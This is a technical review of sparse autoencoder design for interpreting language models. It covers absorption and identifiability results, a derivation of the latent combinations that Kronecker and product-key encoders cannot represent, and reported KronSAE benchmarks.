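The blog post *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025) states that a latent never activates for a concept outside the assumed geometry. The post's cluster experiment shows a milder failure, in which latents do fire on the near cluster but also on its neighbours.

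The experiments also treat concepts as mutually exclusive, as the paper acknowledges. A text can be both French and a contract, and if a network adds a fixed vector for "French", a flat boundary may be the right shape. SpaDE itself assumes that distance separates concepts, and it can split one concept into overly specialised latents. The evidence shows that the nonlinearity affects which concepts a flat SAE isolates, but it does not show how often language models store concepts in shapes that ReLU or TopK handles badly.

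### Sparse training rules out nested latents

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, examines what the training loss alone implies, leaving out the encoder. The loss is the older one, squared error plus an $\ell_1$ penalty, and the atoms have unit length. The activations can take any non-negative values, as if the encoder were perfect.

Let $m_j$ be the average activation of latent $j$, and $\theta_{ij}$ the angle between atoms $i$ and $j$. At any local optimum, every pair of latents must satisfy

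$$\min_{z_i = 0}\left(\frac{z_j}{m_j} - 1\right) \;\le\; -\cos\theta_{ij} \;\le\; \max_{z_i = 0}\left(\frac{z_j}{m_j} - 1\right),$$

where the minimum and maximum run over the inputs on which latent $i$ is off. (The full condition treats all latents jointly and uses a convex hull.)

Suppose latent $i$ is "starts with S" and latent $j$ is "short". Latent $j$ is off whenever latent $i$ is off, so both bounds equal $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta_{ij} = 1$, which would make the two atoms identical. So a dictionary with separate atoms for the two concepts, each firing whenever its concept is present, is not an optimum.

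Absorption removes the conflict. The broad latent now stays off on "short", and the cosine similarity of the atoms is 0.71. The narrow latent is sometimes on when the broad one is off. If the narrow latent fires on 1 percent of all inputs, always with the same strength, the bounds are $-1$ and 99, and $-0.71$ lies between them, so the condition holds. It also holds with the roles reversed. Feature splitting also resolves the conflict by replacing the broad latent with several that never overlap.

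Dorrell's condition strengthens the earlier explanation of absorption, in which the penalty falls as separate atoms gradually shift to absorbed ones. Shi and colleagues caution that this shift covers only one family of solutions and does not prove that the best dictionary absorbs. Dorrell's condition excludes nested pairs, in which one latent fires only when the other does, from every local optimum of this loss, although it does not determine what replaces them. A tree-structured dictionary requires such pairs.

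Dorrell derives three further effects from the same loss:

- **Missing narrow concepts distort broad atoms.** If a dictionary has an atom for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" atom includes some of the labrador direction, even if the network keeps the two perpendicular.
- **Some quantities need two latents.** In one-dimensional data with a small penalty, a quantity that sits at its minimum less than half the time gets two latents with opposite atoms, because activations cannot be negative.
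- **Wide dictionaries merge concepts that occur together.** The French contract has activations of 3 and 2, which cost 5 under the $\ell_1$ penalty. A single atom pointing straight at $x$ reconstructs it equally well at a cost of $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6. With unlimited width, an optimal dictionary can give every direction in which data occur its own atom.

The last effect matters for judging structured designs, because a wide flat dictionary can learn the same "French contract" latent that excluding a combination encourages. *Tree SAE* gives the example of a "red triangle" latent, which lowers L0 with the same reconstruction even though "red" and "triangle" are independent. Narrow dictionaries have a different fault, *hedging*. Shi and colleagues describe how an SAE with fewer latents than concepts can reduce its error by merging correlated concepts into one latent.

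Dorrell tested the condition on a public SAE for GPT-2 small. None of the about 14 million pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated it on the training text, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, one latent that detected French loan words in English text fired widely on French text, including every time a latent for "as/like" fired. A nested pair found on unfamiliar data may therefore reflect the change of data more than a hierarchy in the network.

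The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it doesn't cover TopK. *C²R* (2026) gives a related explanation, attributing splitting and absorption to losses that are computed separately for each input and don't measure whether latents behave consistently across inputs. It reports that penalizing inconsistency reduces both without worsening reconstruction. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), studies of toy models generally find that flat SAEs learn the right atoms in favourable conditions but fail in specific ways when concepts form a hierarchy.

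### When one parent atom is cheaper than its children

Sparsity can also cause the opposite loss, in which narrow concepts disappear into a broad one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this lowers the loss. Their model has these parts:

- $v$ is a unit vector for the parent concept, such as "fruit".
- $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ are unit vectors for what distinguishes each child, such as "apple" or "pear". They are perpendicular to $v$ and to one another.
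- $\alpha$ is the strength of these distinguishing parts, so the atom of child $i$ is $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$.
- $k$ is the number of children present on the input, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each active latent.

If the set $A$ of children is present, the activation is

$$x = \sum_{i \in A} u_i = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i \in A} r_i .$$

A dictionary of child atoms reconstructs this exactly with $k$ active latents, at a cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the parent atom uses one latent with activation $k$ and loses the distinguishing parts, at a cost of $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$. For $k \ge 2$, the parent atom is at least as cheap when

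$$\lambda \;\ge\; \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} .$$

Suppose a text mentions an apple, a banana and a pear, so $k = 3$, and let $\alpha = 0.5$. The threshold is then $0.25 \times 3/2 = 0.375$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Three child atoms | One parent atom | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 1.05 | Children |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.25 | Parent |

At the higher penalty, the "fruit" feature has activation 3, and the dictionary no longer identifies which fruits are present. The reconstruction still captures 92 percent of the activation's squared length (9 of 9.75).

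The formula covers only these two options. They tie at a loss of 1.125 when $\lambda = 0.375$, but a third code has a lower loss of 1.11. It uses only two of the three child atoms, with activations of about 1.44, so it misses one fruit and overstates the other two.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues call the loss of the children "parent absorption" and distinguish it from the feature absorption that Chanin and colleagues measured. Their model also favours feature absorption, because the decomposition a researcher would probably want, with "fruit" active alongside whatever distinguishes an apple, always uses one more latent than a decomposition into child atoms.

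The evidence for the threshold is strongest in synthetic data. Comparing losses directly, without training, showed that the formula predicted to within 15 percent the point at which the parent had the lower loss on half the samples, across 30 settings. In a separate test, trained TopK SAEs changed over at the predicted sparsity, give or take one step of $K$, in 12 of 16 settings.

Results on Pythia-160m, a small language model, are weaker. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues preregistered a test that required a correlation of $-0.6$ or lower between the predicted threshold and their measure of absorption. The test failed with a correlation of $+0.41$, which they traced to differences in family size. They then developed a measure that compares how well a family's parent and child directions match SAE atoms. On word families reserved for a final test, it correlated with the predicted threshold at $-0.61$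 in layer 6 and $-0.91$ in layer 11. These correlations hold family size constant, so the predicted threshold varies only with how much the children differ. The results support a general tendency, but not the formula's dependence on $k$.

### Two training runs can give different answers

If a flat dictionary simply revealed the network's concepts, training it twice should give the same result. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE nearly *identifiable* if independent training runs produce approximately the same atoms and codes, apart from their order and sign. This is weaker than recovering the network's true concepts, but researchers can check it without knowing those concepts.

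They prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable supports. For some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but gives different supports on some inputs. The two readings of $(1.2, 1.6, 0)$ in the earlier example illustrate this.

They also prove that two SAEs nearly agree under four conditions:

1. Both have a low reconstruction error.
2. The atoms nearly preserve the lengths of codes (the restricted isometry property), at least for the supports of any two observed inputs combined.
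3. Supports vary enough. For any latents $i$ and $j$, some pairs of inputs must share latent $i$ and no other, and some pairs must share nothing while one contains $i$ and the other $j$.
4. Activations vary enough within each support. (They strengthened this condition after a computer-checked version of the proof exposed a gap.)

Strict trees and blocks break the third condition. In a tree, two supports that share a child also share its parent, and with blocks, two supports that share one element share its whole block. The guarantee therefore does not apply to these structures, although they might still be identifiable for other reasons.

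Each SAE in the experiments had 4,096 latents and $K = 40$. Overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, averaged over inputs.

| SAE | Synthetic data: error | Overlap | Pythia-160m: error | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.40 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.63 |
| Also a penalty for violating condition 2 | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.53 |
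| Also a five-step encoder | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.38 |

The synthetic data put TopK at a disadvantage because half the true strengths were negative. On Pythia-160m, an overlap of 0.40 means that two runs of the standard flat SAE agree on roughly 23 of the 40 active latents. The five-step encoder, which corrects its code repeatedly, had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest overlap, so better reconstruction did not make the results more reproducible. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions.

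### The right baseline for a structured dictionary

Several flat SAEs with the same width and sparsity, trained on the same data, are a better standard for a structured dictionary than perfect recovery, which flat dictionaries do not achieve either. If two of the flat SAEs already differ on 17 of 40 active latents, a similar difference between a flat and a structured SAE is no evidence that the structure has hidden any features.

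A tree can also preserve combinations that ordinary sparse training removes, for example by keeping "starts with S" active on "short". This gain may outweigh the loss of another pair, depending on how often each pair occurs and what the researcher is looking for. If the flat dictionary had already merged the other pair into a single latent, the tree loses less by excluding it.

The losses caused by sparse training depend on the data, the width and the penalty, so a researcher may recover a concept by changing them. A hard constraint, by contrast, applies in every run, although training still influences which concepts end up in an excluded combination. The advantage of a hard constraint is that researchers can work out from the architecture alone which sets of latents can never be active together.

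## Kronecker and product-key encoders: which combinations they exclude

Kronecker and product-key encoders both save computation by computing two short lists of numbers and combining each entry of one with each entry of the other, instead of comparing the activation with a separate encoder row for every latent. Two lists of 1,000 entries each give a million latents from 2,000 encoder rows. But the million scores cannot vary independently, so certain supports (sets of active latents) are impossible. Except where a source is named, the derivations and counts below are original and use only the published equations.

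### How a Kronecker encoder scores its latents

The KronSAE of Kurochkin and colleagues divides its latents into $h$ heads. It encodes an activation in these steps:

1. In each head, multiply the activation by $m + n$ encoder rows and set negative results to zero. This gives the *pre-latents* $p_1, \dots, p_m$ (the "base") and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ (the "extension").
2. Give latent $(i,j)$ of the head the score
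$$z_{ij} = \sqrt{p_i\,q_j}\,,$$
which is zero unless both pre-latents are positive.
3. Pool the scores of all heads, keep the $K$ largest and set the rest to zero.
4. Reconstruct the activation with an ordinary decoder, in which every latent has its own atom.

Each head has $mn$ latents, so a dictionary with $h$ heads has $F = hmn$ latents. The square root keeps scores on the same scale as the pre-latents. If both pre-latents are 4, the score is 4; without the square root, it would be 16.

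Consider a head with the bases "French" and "German" and the extensions "contract" and "poem". Suppose the pre-latents are 4 for French, 1 for German, 9 for contract and 4 for poem. The head then produces these scores:

| | contract (9) | poem (4) |
|---|---|---|
| **French (4)** | 6 | 4 |
| **German (1)** | 3 | 2 |

The published code adds 0.00001 under the square root for numerical stability. A latent with a zero pre-latent therefore scores about 0.003, and TopK can select it if fewer than $K$ latents score higher. Kurochkin and colleagues regard the effect as negligible, but anyone using such a model to determine which latents are active should ignore activations this small.

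### How a product-key memory finds its best slots

In *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) designed their method for a different purpose, which was to give a language model a very large table of learned vectors, of which it reads only a few for each token. Each vector has a key that the model compares with a query. With a flat list of keys, the model would have to compare the query with every key for each token.

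They instead arrange the slots in a grid and build the key of slot $(i,j)$ by joining two half-length keys, one for row $i$ and one for column $j$. The search then works as follows:

1. Compute a query from the activation and split it into two halves.
2. Compare the first half with all row keys to get scores $a_i$, and the second half with all column keys to get scores $b_j$.
3. Keep the $k$ best rows and the $k$ best columns.
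4. Compute $s_{ij} = a_i + b_j$ for the $k^2$ slots where these rows and columns meet, and keep the $k$ best.
5. Turn the $k$ scores into positive weights that sum to 1 (a softmax), and add up the vectors in those slots with these weights.

The result is exact. If row $i$ is not among the $k$ best rows, then $k$ other rows score higher. The slots where those rows meet column $j$ all score higher than $(i,j)$, so $(i,j)$ cannot be in the overall top $k$. The same argument applies to columns.

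For example, let the row scores be 5, 2 and 1, the column scores 4, 3 and 0, and $k = 2$. The two best rows and columns give four candidates with sums of 9, 8, 6 and 5. The search selects slots $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$ without computing sums for the five slots that aren't candidates. Lample and colleagues used a 512 by 512 grid with $k = 32$ in their main experiments. With these settings, the search needs 1,024 comparisons with half-length keys and 1,024 sums, instead of 262,144 comparisons with full keys.

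The grid did not harm the language model. At 147,000 slots, the largest size at which Lample and colleagues trained both versions, product keys gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 20.7, compared with 22.1 for flat keys. The model also used nearly all its slots with product keys, but only a tenth of them with flat keys. However, the language model trained together with its memory and could adapt its internal representations to the grid, whereas a sparse dictionary has to describe a network that trained without it.

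The research group EleutherAI used the same search as the encoder of a *transcoder*, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. Its code sets negative sums to zero instead of applying a softmax. EleutherAI notes that the design cannot represent arbitrary combinations of latents, but does not work out which combinations the design excludes.

### One rule for both encoders

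Taking logarithms turns the Kronecker score into a sum:

$$\ln z_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln p_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln q_j .$$

TopK depends only on the order of the scores, and logarithms preserve that order. A Kronecker head with positive pre-latents therefore selects the same latents as a product-key grid with $a_i = \tfrac12 \ln p_i$ and $b_j = \tfrac12 \ln q_j$. The softmax in the original product-key memory turns sums back into products by making each weight proportional to $e^{a_i} e^{b_j}$.

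The encoders differ when a factor is zero or negative. In KronSAE, a zero pre-latent turns off every latent in its row or column. In EleutherAI's version, a row score of 5 and a column score of $-2$ add to 3, so the latent can still be active.

### A diagonal pair needs a third latent

Before selection, latent $(i,j)$ of a Kronecker head has a positive score exactly when $p_i$ and $q_j$ are both positive. The latents with positive scores therefore form a full rectangle of every active base paired with every active extension. If French, German, contract and poem are all present to any degree, all four combinations of language and text type have positive scores.

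TopK then removes the weakest scores. This permits more supports, but it does not permit all of them. Two latents form a *diagonal pair* if they share neither a row nor a column, like "French contract" $(1,1)$ and "German poem" $(2,2)$. For any such pair,

$$z_{11}\,z_{22} = \sqrt{p_1 q_1 p_2 q_2} = z_{12}\,z_{21} .$$

In a Kronecker encoder, $z_{11}z_{22} = z_{12}z_{21}$, so $z_{12}$ and $z_{21}$ cannot both be smaller than the lesser of $z_{11}$ and $z_{22}$. If TopK keeps both $z_{11}$ and $z_{22}$, it therefore also keeps at least one of $z_{12}$ and $z_{21}$. The only exception is a tie, which requires all four scores to be equal. The same holds for product keys, because $s_{11} + s_{22} = s_{12} + s_{21}$. Other heads make no difference, since TopK applies the same cutoff to every head.

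Suppose a publisher draws up a French contract for a German poem, and the network represents "French contract" at strength 6 and "German poem" at strength 2. Here are two of the ways in which the encoder could produce these two scores:

| Pre-latents: French, German, contract, poem | French contract | French poem | German contract | German poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 9, 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
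| 1, 4, 36, 1 | 6 | 1 | 12 | 2 |

In the first case, "German poem" is active only when all four latents are. If TopK keeps only two latents from this head, they are "French contract" and "French poem". In the second case, three active latents are enough, but the strongest is the false one, "German contract".

This happens whenever a diagonal pair is active with only one companion. If $(1,2)$ is off, its score is below both $z_{11}$ and $z_{22}$, so the companion's score, $z_{21} = z_{11}z_{22}/z_{12}$, must exceed both. The head can represent which languages and which kinds of text are present, but not reliably which language belongs to which kind of text.

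The 16 possible supports of a 2 by 2 head divide as follows:

| Active latents in the head | Supports | Possible before selection | Possible after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two in the same row or column | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A diagonal pair alone | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **10** | **14** |

The middle column still applies on inputs where at most $K$ latents in the whole dictionary have positive scores, because TopK then removes nothing.

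### Counting the possible supports

In larger heads, the latents that TopK keeps active form a staircase when the rows are sorted by $p_i$ and the columns by $q_j$. They fill each row from the left, and no row extends further than the one above it. Bényi and Hajnal (2015), in *Combinatorics of poly-Bernoulli numbers*, call a grid of zeros and ones *lonesum* if its row and column totals determine it completely. A grid is not lonesum if it contains a diagonal pair of ones with zeros at the other two corners, because swapping the pair for the opposite diagonal leaves all totals the same. Every grid without such a pair is lonesum, and sorting its rows and columns always produces a staircase.

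Every staircase is also achievable. Bapat (2018), in *Maximizing spectral radius and number of spanning trees in bipartite graphs*, cites a proof that the staircases are exactly the patterns that result from adding a row number to a column number and applying a cutoff. The possible supports after TopK are therefore the lonesum grids. Bényi and Hajnal give their number as

$$N(m,n) = \sum_{t \ge 0} (t!)^2\, S(m+1,\,t+1)\, S(n+1,\,t+1),$$

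where $t$ is the number of steps in the staircase and $S(a,b)$ is the number of ways to divide $a$ objects into $b$ non-empty classes. For a 4 by 4 head, the sum is $1 + 225 + 2{,}500 + 3{,}600 + 576 = 6{,}902$. The first term is the empty support, and the second counts the staircases with a single step, which are the full rectangles. These two terms give the 226 supports that are possible before selection.

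| Head | All sets of latents | Before selection | After TopK | Share possible after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 88% |
| 3 by 3 | 512 | 50 | 230 | 45% |
| 4 by 4 | 65,536 | 226 | 6,902 | 11% |
| 5 by 5 | 33,554,432 | 962 | 329,462 | 1% |

The counts after TopK match *Array read by antidiagonals*, a table in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences that also covers heads with unequal sides. These counts apply when $K$ is large enough to fill the whole head and the pre-latents can take any values. In a real SAE, all the scores come from one activation vector, so some combinations across heads may be unreachable. A flat SAE with more latents than dimensions has the same limitation.

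A head with only one base excludes no combinations, because any subset of a single row is a staircase. But it doesn't make the encoder smaller, since it needs $n + 1$ encoder rows for $n$ latents.

Compressed sensing theory suggests that having fewer possible supports helps, but the benefit here is small. The rule excludes about nine in ten supports. This reduces the number of bits needed to specify a support by only a fifth, from 16 for any subset of 16 latents to 12.8 for one of the 6,902 staircases.

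### How often the rule matters

A head contains $mn(m-1)(n-1)/2$ diagonal pairs out of $mn(mn-1)/2$ pairs in total. The share of pairs that cannot be active alone in the head is therefore

$$\frac{(m-1)(n-1)}{mn-1} .$$

This is 60 percent for a 4 by 4 head and 99.8 percent for a grid of 1,024 by 1,024. In a dictionary with many heads, most pairs span two heads, so the rule does not affect them. With 1,024 heads of 4 by 4, it affects 73,728 of about 134 million pairs, or 0.055 percent.

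That figure understates the effect, because each input has many pairs of active latents (496 when $K = 32$). The next table shows the average number of diagonal pairs if the 32 latents needed to represent an input were scattered at random over a dictionary of 16,384. A flat encoder for such a dictionary has 16,384 rows.

| Head size | Heads | Encoder rows | Diagonal share of all pairs | Diagonal pairs per input |
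|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 0.006% | 0.03 |
| 4 by 4 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 0.055% | 0.27 |
| 8 by 8 | 256 | 4,096 | 0.30% | 1.5 |
| 128 by 128 | 1 | 256 | 98.4% | 488 |

If latents were placed at random in 4 by 4 heads, about one input in four would contain at least one diagonal pair, and the encoder would have to drop a latent or add a false one. Training does not place latents at random, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. In the table, heads that save more encoder rows also exclude more pairs. Heads of 2 by 2 exclude the fewest pairs but need as many encoder rows as a flat SAE.

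The rule is stricter for larger sets. If $s$ slots are active and no two of them share a row or column, at least $s(s+1)/2$ slots must be active in total. In a staircase, each row covers all the columns that shorter rows cover. If we order the $s$ rows from shortest to longest, the $i$-th row therefore covers its own slot's column and those of the $i-1$ slots before it, so it has at least $i$ active slots. Summing over the rows gives $s(s+1)/2$.

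Thus, for all four latents on the diagonal of a 4 by 4 head to be active, at least ten of the head's 16 latents must be active. In a dictionary that is a single large grid, activating eight latents, no two of which share a row or column, would require at least 36 active latents in total. With $K = 32$, there can be at most seven such latents, however large the grid.

### Strengths are tied too

The $mn$ scores of a head depend on only $m + n - 1$ independent numbers. The head has $m + n$ pre-latents, but doubling every $p_i$ and halving every $q_j$ changes no score, which removes one degree of freedom. The 16 scores of a 4 by 4 head therefore depend on seven independent numbers, and the roughly one million scores of a 1,024 by 1,024 grid depend on 2,047.

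This restriction applies even when the support is correct. If "French contract", "French poem" and "German contract" have activations of 6, 4 and 3, then the activation of "German poem" must be 2. If the network represents "German poem" at strength 5, the encoder must get at least one of the four activations wrong.

The ties matter only when the support contains all four corners of a rectangle, as in this example. Latents in a single row can take any strengths, because each has its own extension. Three latents in an L shape can also vary independently, as long as the one at the corner of the L is strong enough to keep the latent at the rectangle's fourth corner below the cutoff.

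When each pair's score is a sum, the four scores must satisfy $s_{11} + s_{22} = s_{12} + s_{21}$. If $s_{11} = 6$, $s_{12} = 4$ and $s_{21} = 3$, then $s_{22}$ must be 1, instead of the 2 it would be if the scores were products.

### Spreading concepts over heads

The rule applies within a head, so training can avoid it by putting "French contract" and "German poem" in different heads. However, a set of latents can co-activate in every combination without false latents only if no two of them are diagonal, so in each head the set must lie within a single row or column. Such a set therefore has at most $h \times \max(m,n)$ latents. This limit is 4,096 out of 16,384 latents for 1,024 heads of 4 by 4, and 1,024 out of more than a million for a single grid of 1,024 by 1,024.

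The other latents are still useful if their concepts rarely occur together, as with languages, since a passage is usually in only one. The constraint on a diagonal pair does no harm if the network never represents both concepts on the same input. But Kurochkin and colleagues report that correlated features tend to end up in the same head, which increases the chance of conflicts unless those features also share a row or column.

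### Several heads that read the same grid

In Lample and colleagues' memory, four heads search the same grid, each with its own query and its own row and column keys, and the model sums their outputs. The combined support is a union of four staircases, which need not be a staircase. If one head selects "French contract" and another selects "German poem", both can be active without "French poem" or "German contract" also being active.

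London (2026), in *Edge partitions into induced-$2K_2$-free bipartite graphs*, analyses how many staircases are needed to make up a given pattern. Suppose the pattern contains $s$ slots, no two of which share a row or column, and none of the other slots where their rows and columns cross. A staircase inside the pattern can then contain at most one of the $s$ slots, because two of them would force a crossing slot to be active. The memory therefore needs $s$ heads to activate $s$ such slots and nothing else. In London's contrasting example, a full grid of any size with only the diagonal missing splits into two staircases, one above the diagonal and one below.

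Additional heads therefore help most with dense patterns, but the supports in a sparse dictionary are scattered. Among 32 random slots in a 512 by 512 grid, only about two pairs share a row or column on average, so four heads cannot select such a set exactly. Each head in the original memory also always reads $k$ slots, so when only one of them is wanted, the head can at best give the others very small weights.

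KronSAE does not have this option, because each latent belongs to one head. Training could store the same concept in two heads, but this uses an extra latent and splits the concept between the two.

### What a free decoder can change

Neither encoder restricts the atoms. KronSAE initializes each atom as the sum of its base and extension rows, scaled to unit length, but training can then move it anywhere. Any concept can therefore occupy any slot in a grid.

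Four concepts fit into a 2 by 2 head in three essentially different ways. Each arrangement makes two of the six pairs diagonal, so training can settle on the arrangement whose diagonal pairs occur together least often. Rearranging the concepts changes which combinations the encoder excludes, but not how many. In a 4 by 4 head, 72 of the 120 pairs are always diagonal.

A free decoder can also make a false activation nearly harmless to the reconstruction by shrinking the false latent's atom almost to zero. If the atom for "German contract" is that small, "French contract" and "German poem" can be active together and the extra latent adds almost nothing, though it still takes up one of the $K$ places.

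A head can combine at most $m + n - 1$ concepts freely in this way, because that many numbers determine all its scores. The latents in the first row and first column, for example, reach this limit. A 4 by 4 head could thus hold seven freely combinable concepts if its other nine latents were left empty. It would then compute eight pre-latents to encode seven concepts, which a flat encoder could do with seven rows. If every head were used this way, the encoder would lose its efficiency advantage over a flat one.

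### Pre-latents with several meanings

For concepts to share a row, they must share a base pre-latent, which seems to require that they have something in common. Kurochkin and colleagues found that this is not necessary. In one 4 by 4 head, a single base responded to the suffix "-like", to directional terms and to spiritual concepts. Its four combinations with the extensions represented these latents:

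- analogies made with "-like"
- terms for steroids and hormones
- concepts of spirituality and consciousness
- directional terms for regions

These concepts have little to do with one another, but they share a row, so any subset of them can be active at once. The description of the base does not mention steroids, and Kurochkin and colleagues count the steroid latent as an apparently new meaning that the combination produced. They also suggest that the base may encode its different meanings partly through its strength. If so, the ties between strengths become more awkward, because a change in the base rescales every latent in the row.

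Multiple meanings give training more freedom in arranging concepts, but they do not enlarge the rows. The other twelve latents in the head use the same four extensions, and the head still has 72 diagonal pairs. Pre-latent labels are also a poor guide to what a head excludes. Each latent's position in the grid and what it detects are a better starting point for finding a hidden combination.

### Changing the scores or the cutoff

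The derivation assumes a single cutoff for all latents. A JumpReLU encoder can give each latent its own threshold $\theta_{ij}$, which weakens the rule. If $\theta_{12}\,\theta_{21}$ is larger than $\theta_{11}\,\theta_{22}$, then $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ can be active while the other two stay off. The reverse is then impossible, because whenever $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ are both active, $z_{11}z_{22}$ exceeds $\theta_{11}\,\theta_{22}$, so at least one of $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ is also active. Individual thresholds raise the number of possible supports in a 2 by 2 head from 14 to 15. The thresholds learned in training determine which diagonal remains excluded, and it is the same one for every input.

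A more thorough remedy changes how rows and columns combine. Huang, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network*, noticed a consequence of summed scores in memory layers. The best slot combines the best row with the best column, so the second-best slot must share one of them. They considered this a serious limit on the diversity of the selection. Their UltraMem gives each row and each column $r$ numbers instead of one and computes

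$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a=1}^{r}\sum_{b=1}^{r} R_{ai}\, C_{ab}\, T_{bj},$$

where $R$ holds the row numbers, $T$ holds the column numbers and $C$ is a small learned matrix. With $r = 2$, a 2 by 2 grid can have any four scores. In larger grids, $r = 2$ already allows any number of mutually diagonal slots to have the highest scores. One way is to assign each chosen row and its column the same point on a circle, so that their product is largest where the points coincide. With many slots, however, the winning margins become small.

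To keep the search fast, UltraMem first shortlists rows and columns using an approximation that gives each one a single number, then applies the full formula only to the shortlist. It can therefore exclude a slot before computing its exact score.

Assigning vectors to slots by a fixed random shuffle changes which vectors form diagonal pairs, but not how many such pairs there are. UltraMem enlarges its memory without storing more vectors by computing several transformed versions of each stored vector on demand. It assigns these versions to slots at random because the versions of one vector would otherwise share a column and might be selected together more often. *UltraMemV2* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose as removing an unnecessary bias that row and column scoring introduces. In an interpretability dictionary, the shuffle would also separate related latents that could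 otherwise have shared a row.

Richer scores also need more encoder rows per latent in small heads. An SAE that computed each of these numbers with its own encoder row would need $r(m+n)$ rows per head. For a 4 by 4 head with $r = 2$, that is 16 rows for 16 latents, as many as a flat encoder uses. With the same $r$, a 1,024 by 1,024 grid would need 4,096 rows for about a million latents, so richer scores are practical for large grids, where the simple rule excludes almost every pair.

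## What trained product-structured systems show

Training determines which concepts end up in the combinations that a Kronecker or product-key encoder excludes, and therefore how much harm the exclusion does. No published work appears to test directly whether a trained system drops or misreports a diagonal pair (two latents that share neither a row nor a column of the grid). Most published results measure average quality, such as reconstruction error over many inputs. The absorption and correlation results for KronSAE come closer to such a test because they concern latents that are active together.

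### KronSAE's reconstruction

*Train Sparse Autoencoders Efficiently by Utilizing Features Correlation* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025, first version) compared KronSAE with a TopK SAE at equal computation. The experiments used the residual stream (the running activation vector that each layer reads and adds to) of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, with text from educational web pages. The main runs used Qwen and dictionaries of 32,768 to 131,072 latents. KronSAE needs less computation per token, so it could train on more text within the same budget.

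| Tokens for the TopK SAE | KronSAE's explained variance | Saving in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | up to 4.3% higher | 54.7% |
| 500 million | 0.8% higher | 43.8% |
| 1 billion | about equal | 46.1% |

KronSAE's lead is largest when training is shortest. This may be because, as in compressed sensing, a correct assumption about structure helps most when data are scarce. But KronSAE was also trained on more text, and extra text matters most in short runs, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

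The later version trains both designs on the same number of tokens, with 16,384 to 65,536 latents. It reports that KronSAE uses over 40 percent fewer encoder operations, with a loss of under 1 percent in explained variance. KronSAE fully matches the TopK SAE when each head has a single base ($m = 1$). Such a head excludes no combinations and doesn't reduce the number of encoder rows, so this match isn't evidence that the restriction is harmless.

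The choice of nonlinearity made a larger difference than the Kronecker structure did:

| Explained variance at | L0 = 32 | L0 = 50 | L0 = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.852 |
| KronSAE with TopK | 0.814 | 0.840 | 0.853 |
| JumpReLU | 0.813 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| KronSAE with JumpReLU | 0.790 | 0.817 | 0.828 |

KronSAE reconstructs worse with JumpReLU, even though JumpReLU's separate thresholds for each latent should relax the diagonal rule slightly. Something other than the number of permitted supports must cause that loss. Similarly, removing the square root from KronSAE's score lowered explained variance by 0.003 to 0.012, even though the order of the scores stays the same and TopK can therefore select the same supports.

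Differences of this size are also close to the noise. Kurochkin and colleagues trained two flat Gated SAEs, which decide whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. One explained 0.831 of the variance at an L0 of 68, and the other explained 0.813 at an L0 of 63. The small difference in sparsity probably doesn't fully explain that gap. A Gated KronSAE with heads of 2 by 8 reached 0.821, between the two.

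Four runs from the first version, each trained on one billion tokens, help separate the effect of encoder size from that of head size.

| Latents | Head size | Encoder rows | Diagonal share of pairs in a head | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 2 by 4 | 24,576 | 43% | 0.834 |
| 32,768 | 4 by 8 | 12,288 | 68% | 0.822 |
| 65,536 | 2 by 4 | 49,152 | 43% | 0.844 |
| 65,536 | 4 by 8 | 24,576 | 68% | 0.835 |

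Larger heads reconstruct worse at both dictionary sizes. But the two runs with 24,576 encoder rows reconstruct almost equally well, although one has larger heads. The number of encoder rows may therefore limit reconstruction more than the excluded combinations do. This comparison is only suggestive, because the run with larger heads also has twice as many latents, which could compensate for a loss from exclusion.

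### Absorption and interpretability scores

On Qwen, KronSAE had less feature absorption, both partial and complete, than a TopK SAE at every sparsity level from 16 to 256 active latents. Feature splitting was about equal. Kurochkin and colleagues argue that a specialised concept stays within its own head and so cannot fully absorb a broader concept in another head. The architecture does not ensure this, because every latent has a free atom. The atom for "short" can include the "starts with S" direction even when the latents for the two concepts are in different heads.

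The shared factors are another possible explanation, but nobody has tested it. For absorption to occur, the broad latent has to switch off on the word "short". A flat encoder can do this by changing that latent's own row of weights, but a KronSAE encoder has to lower a shared pre-latent, which also weakens every other latent in the same row or column of the head. If this side effect discourages absorption, then the shared factors help preserve some combinations even though they exclude others.

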